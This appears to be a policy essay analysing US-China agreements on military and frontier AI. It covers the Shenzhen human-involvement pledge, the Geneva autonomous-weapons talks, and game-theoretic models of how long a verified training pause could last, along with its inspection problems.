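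A government's position on military rules seems to depend less on how far it is behind the leader in AI than on whether it expects to have a usable autonomous weapon soon. In the race models, a distant state stays out because it has almost no chance of winning the single prize, but a weapon doesn't have to be the best to be useful. The twentieth-best attack drone can still destroy a tank, so a country well behind the leader could gain from building one and would give up that gain by signing a ban. Followers such as China expect to have usable weapons soon, as do some states that are distant in frontier AI. Most distant states don't expect to, and they provide most of the support for a treaty.

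### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the latest round of weapons talks in Geneva. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

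Bessent described the agreement in three ways with different meanings. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover every shot. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy the last version by ordering an offensive in which thousands of drones then chose their own targets.

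He did not define a major action or explain what the human would have to do. Approving each target is very different from approving a plan, and a person who has three seconds to reject a computer's recommendation is only weakly involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Without definitions or inspections, neither country could show that the other had broken the agreement.

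The agreement places the same obligation on both countries and, on its narrowest reading, requires them to give up almost nothing, much like the incident channel they had set up in September. It could still have some value, because neither government, whether leading or following in AI, would want a computer to start a war between them. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the broadest of Bessent's versions would go much further. Bessent said in an interview that competition over AI would not affect the new agreement, and also that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

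### Where the Geneva talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal that all the others support.

In 2023, states told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument without settling whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

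The experts' mandate ended in 2026, and the parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what came next. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as an opponent too.

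The parties gave the experts two more years after talks that ran through the final night. Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", not to negotiate one. He said negotiators dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The parties will not decide whether the result should be binding until the experts finish drafting in 2028.

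Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Switzerland is right that the experts are now to draft an instrument rather than just elements of one. But every state that opposed a binding treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty elsewhere. Norway and other governments did this with cluster bombs after similar talks stalled, and completed a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be much stricter than anything the Geneva talks are likely to produce, but it would probably leave out most of the states that build the weapons. Some members might also leave if they felt threatened. Lithuania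 left the cluster-bomb treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they thought they might need those weapons against Russia.

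## Terms that could suit both a leader and a follower

Governments could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without the states that build them, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States or China would leave out most of the developers it needed to restrain. Any proposal for frontier AI therefore has to offer something to both countries. Each proposal can be judged by what the leader gives up, what the follower gets and what stops either from cheating.

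### A verified halt

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it is meant to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly.

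The treaty would limit how much computation a developer could use to train a new model and where anyone could keep large numbers of AI chips.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² calculations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Only in monitored facilities |

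Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect fairly small companies. The ban on training would also start below the amount of computation used to train existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

A ceiling on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. On past trends, the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds every year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations now would take only 10²⁴ in two years, and developers could then train it legally. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The drafters think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary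 skills. The research restriction is probably the easiest part of the treaty to break, because counting chips doesn't reveal new training methods.

The drafters accept that their treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, but the lead might last longer than they suggest. American companies could apparently keep using models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match them. A Chinese negotiator would see this as freezing the American lead in place. The United States would mainly lose the chance to use its larger supply of chips to train still better models.

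Countries that joined the treaty could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused would face export controls and sanctions. Members could ultimately act to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues think this enforcement is essential because a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. They also thought in 2025 that neither government feared superintelligence enough to agree, so they propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency.

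### How long a pause could last

Even if both countries stopped, each would have less and less time to react if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how quickly that time runs out when the follower starts six months behind.

If the leader halts, such a follower needs about 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has been learning from the leader. Suppose it makes one month of progress each month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from the leader's more advanced work. Once the leader stops, there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The follower moves at 0.6 of its old speed when half the gap is left, and at 0.2 just before it draws level. Gan's simplest formula for the time it needs is

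catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month (0.8/6, or about 13%) and u is the initial ratio of learning to own research (0.8/0.2, or 4). The answer is about 12 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use similar reasoning to argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

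If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to a secret restart, even though neither country's models have changed during the pause.

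To see when an agreement would fail, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both keep and 1 from a race. A country that restarts in secret gets 3.2 if its rival fails to find out within the response window, and 1 if the rival finds out and restarts too. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is worth

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than complying. Keeping the chance of detection at 32% costs more as the window shrinks, because inspectors have less time. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is all it gains by pausing instead of racing.

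| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months. Cooperation could last 31.8 of the planned 36 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would never start if monitoring cost twice as much.

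These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. If the leader's own secret programme also gets faster as it acquires chips, cooperation lasts 12.4 months. In the main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, whereas China has about a seventh of America's. By Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would catch up in about ten months, and cooperation would last about eight months.

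Greater fear of a race can make a pause harder to enforce. If a race had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, as the scenario estimates, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be less deadly and the threat would be believable, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4.

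The direction of the main result seems much more reliable than the dates. In the model, the window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that limited the supply of chips would last longer. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using current AI.

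Deterring a rational cheater is also a fairly low standard. A 32% chance of detection means a 68% chance that cheating succeeds. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them 5.2. A government that wanted to feel safe, and not just make cheating unprofitable, would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

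### Fixed terms and ways out

A follower has more reason to accept second place for five years than forever, and a leader that isn't sure about the danger has more reason to accept a limit it can later reconsider. But Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that stated when its work would be done. Most of the treaties' exit terms deal with members that want to leave early.

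The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms ran for 15 years with the option of a five-year extension, and a member could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but included a similar exit clause, which the United States used in 2002 so that it could build missile defences.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit on training. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes partly from the 1985 ozone convention, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on limits. Because AI develops much faster,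 Finke would set the limits at the start and decide the conditions for loosening them later.

Such conditions are hard to write. One candidate is that skilled testers fail to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that paid testers could not break on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would also try to meet the wording of a condition without making their models any safer.

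A fixed term would give China some leverage because the agreement would need to be renewed. Non-nuclear states gave up similar leverage in 1995, when they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. But the threat to leave gives the most leverage to the country that expects to win a race. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts on schedule. The United States could therefore use each renewal to demand better terms, so a fixed term protects China less than it seems to.

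The four months' notice that Finke recommends for withdrawal would help if a country left openly, because the other side would lose little ground if it could restart its own programme within a month or two. Notice would not help against a country that cheats while remaining a member. With a fixed end date, developers could spend the last months preparing to race again.

### Threatening to throttle China

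In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place (Salib, 2026). They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

A threat can work because China will compare any deal with what happens if it refuses. In the bargaining example from the discussion of race models, the follower would accept even a bare freeze if pressure cut its chance of winning from 20% to below about 11%. The follower would get relief from the pressure, and the leader would give up its freedom to race. Carrying out the threat would also do the leader some harm. The deal would still need inspections, because a threat doesn't help anyone check whether China is complying.

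If the United States threatened to restrict trade in general, China could retaliate. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Washington suspended a rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, while Beijing paused its restrictions on rare earths. By then, American farmers had lost billions of dollars in soybean sales to China (ChinaFile, *Chips and Soybeans*). According to McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. Partial restrictions would cost less, but Beijing knows that they would hurt the United States too. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that American fear of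 trade disruption already gives China leverage.

A narrower threat to cut off chips would hurt the United States less, but it might also worry Beijing less than Washington expects. In December 2025 President Trump offered to let American companies sell high-end chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases of some of those chips. China's internet regulator had already told companies not to buy from Nvidia. But the chip rule of November 2026 was expected to slow down Moonshot, so Chinese companies still need foreign chips, even if their government would prefer that they didn't.

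The hardest part may be convincing China that US pressure would stop if it agreed to a treaty. The United States restricts chip exports mainly to protect its lead, and would still have that motive after signing. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Washington could bargain over the controls or enforce them strictly, but is more likely to take a middle path. In that case, Beijing may see neither a clear penalty for refusing a treaty nor a clear reward for agreeing to one.

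Threats could also confirm a follower's suspicion that arms control with a stronger rival is a step toward its own defeat. Some people in Beijing already seem to suspect this. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange in which its writer told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is weak evidence, since it is one remark by an unnamed person.

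### What the leader could offer

Before they wrote about threats, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that both countries would do best by backing a single laboratory, which would be the best in the world. China would get a share of the frontier, and neither country would have to fear the other's victory if all the important work took place there. But the United States would give up its lead almost completely. Either government could also use what its scientists learned there to run a secret project, so the laboratory would make cheating easier unless inspectors could find such projects. Finke also warns that a global project could become very powerful compared with any one of its members.

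An offer of chips would address China's main practical grievance and be easy to deliver, but it would also shorten the response window. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An American government could reasonably refuse to offer chips in exchange for a pause, because China would need them to break it.

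Renting China computing power, or giving it access to American models, would carry less of this risk because the provider could cut off the service. But Chinese developers could still train their own models on the American models' answers, and Beijing would worry about depending on a rival. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that official talks leave out both export controls and access to American models, and focus on a modest exchange of technical practices on dangers such as cyberattacks. That would be easier to arrange, but it would leave negotiators with little to offer in return for a limit on training.

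Benefits that don't help in a race should be the safest to share. A leader could offer medicines or energy technology developed with AI, or cover a particular cost of complying, as the ozone fund did. Even a modest transfer could help a pause last. Gan doesn't model one, but suppose the leader passed 0.1 of its payoff to the follower for as long as both complied. By the same formulas, the follower would be less tempted to cheat, the shortest workable response window would fall from 6.9 months to 6.1, and cooperation would last about three months longer. A single payment in advance would not have the same effect, because the follower would have to lose the benefit as soon as inspectors caught it cheating.

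Safety research could also suit both countries. If both did the same amount during the pause and could verify it, cooperation in the main example would last 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because the research would make the pause less dangerous and so more valuable to both. The Center for American Progress included shared AI research among its suggestions for the September talks. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, since a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

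A treaty could also let the follower close part of the gap. The United States might halt first, with China halting once it was three months behind. In the simplified example above, halving a six-month gap reduces the time China would need to catch up from about 12 months to about eight. The United States would therefore lose around four months of warning in return for China's consent. Inspection would be harder than under a complete halt, because China would be allowed to train some models but not others. A permanent three-month lag would still leave China in second place, so it might insist on a later stage that closed the rest of the gap.

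In Gan's model, a leader going at full speed uses half of its computing power for research on stronger models. It could cut that share to about 0.9% and still avoid being overtaken, but by the end its lead would be so small that it would have no time to react to anything.

These offers appeal most to a leader that fears losing. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, a leader far enough ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. An American government confident of winning might do the same.

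### Limits that move

A limit that is sensible today may be too strict once researchers understand AI better. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would change over time. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if developers judge their own safeguards, but less so if somebody else can refuse permission.

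The proposal is addressed to companies, but governments could use the same design in a treaty. Suppose American developers reach a limit seven months before Chinese developers and need five months to develop the safeguards required to pass it. They pass the limit two months before the Chinese developers reach it. If the Chinese developers also need five months to develop safeguards, the American lead returns to seven months. If the Americans share their safeguards, the Chinese developers can continue at once and the lead falls to two months. A moving limit could therefore suit either country, depending on whether developers share safeguards and whether each developer can pass the limit separately.

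OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next pieces of text. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at around 0.76.

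Perplexity is attractive because a company can measure it before a model has learned to do anything useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Nearly all of that difference must come from training or other changes after pretraining.

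A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.8 at Anthropic, let alone at DeepSeek. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep that text secret from all of them.

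A limit based on pretraining loss creates another problem for a treaty between the United States and China, because it does not capture improvements made after pretraining. A Chinese developer can make an existing model more capable by training it on American models' answers, a technique called distillation, without lowering its pretraining loss much. American negotiators would probably see this as a loophole.

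Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last should be the easiest for an outsider to check, but none of the three is yet a limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that politicians will otherwise rush to adopt a flawed version.

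### Inspection without giving away secrets

All of these proposals depend on somebody looking inside the other country's AI programme to detect cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections strong enough to reassure one side can make the other less secure. The Baruch Plan ran into the same problem.

This problem can arise quickly, even without a foreign rival. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI risks, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector would presumably see less than METR did, or at least face much stronger objections.

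The arrangement also suggests a partial solution. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether those conclusions depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. Treaty inspectors could likewise see a lot but report only whether a country had complied. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors, and it is hard to think of any they would both accept. Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American group, and Washington would fear that Chinese inspectors were sending methods home.

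The alternative is to design inspections that expose less. A count of chips shows how much computing power a country has and where it is, but not how its developers train models. Scher and colleagues hope to develop tamper-resistant devices on chips that can distinguish training from ordinary use. These would reduce the need for visits, but at first inspectors would need continuing physical access. Checking the ban on research would expose the most, because an interviewer has to understand a new method to judge whether it is legal.

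Stricter treaties tend to expose more secrets. A simple ceiling on computing power would be the easiest to inspect without revealing methods, but better algorithms would steadily weaken it. Banning research would make the ceiling last longer, but verifying the ban would put the leader's most valuable knowledge at risk. The follower, China, would worry more about its hardware, because it might have to reveal smuggled chips or show a rival where its most important data centres are.

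Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets a country could lose through it. At the start of the example, enough monitoring takes resources worth 0.86 from each country, and a pause is worth 1.5 to each. If inspection also exposed secrets worth more than 0.64 to either country, the agreement would fail on the first day. Monitoring that used fewer resources would help only if it also protected secrets.

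### The objections side by side

Some of these terms would work better together. Limiting a halt to a set period could make it less threatening to China, and benefits that continue only while China complies would give it a reason to renew. The threat of new restrictions could stay in reserve. No combination removes every objection, and the table lists the main objections to each proposal.

| Proposal | Leader's main objection | Follower's main objection | What would deter cheating |
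|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | It can't use its advantage in chips | It may stay second for decades | Chip tracking, inspections and the threat to restart |
| Five-year term with a right to leave | Its rival can prepare to race as the end approaches | The leader gains more from leaving | The same checks as for a halt, with notice of withdrawal |
| Threat of throttling | Retaliation would hurt its own economy | The pressure may continue after it agrees | The threatened penalties, but only if someone detects cheating |
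| Joint laboratory | It gives up its lead | It must trust a rival not to run a better project in secret | Inspections outside the laboratory |
| Chips or access to models | They help its rival catch up | The leader can cut off supplies | Loss of future supplies |
| Other shared benefits | It pays for restraint it may not be able to verify | They don't make up for losing the race | Loss of future benefits |
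| Partial catch-up | It has less warning of a breakout | It may still be second | Checks that can tell permitted training from banned training |
| Moving limits based on perplexity | Distillation and reinforcement learning get around them | American companies may set the scale and pass each limit first | A shared test and outside evaluators, neither of which exists yet |
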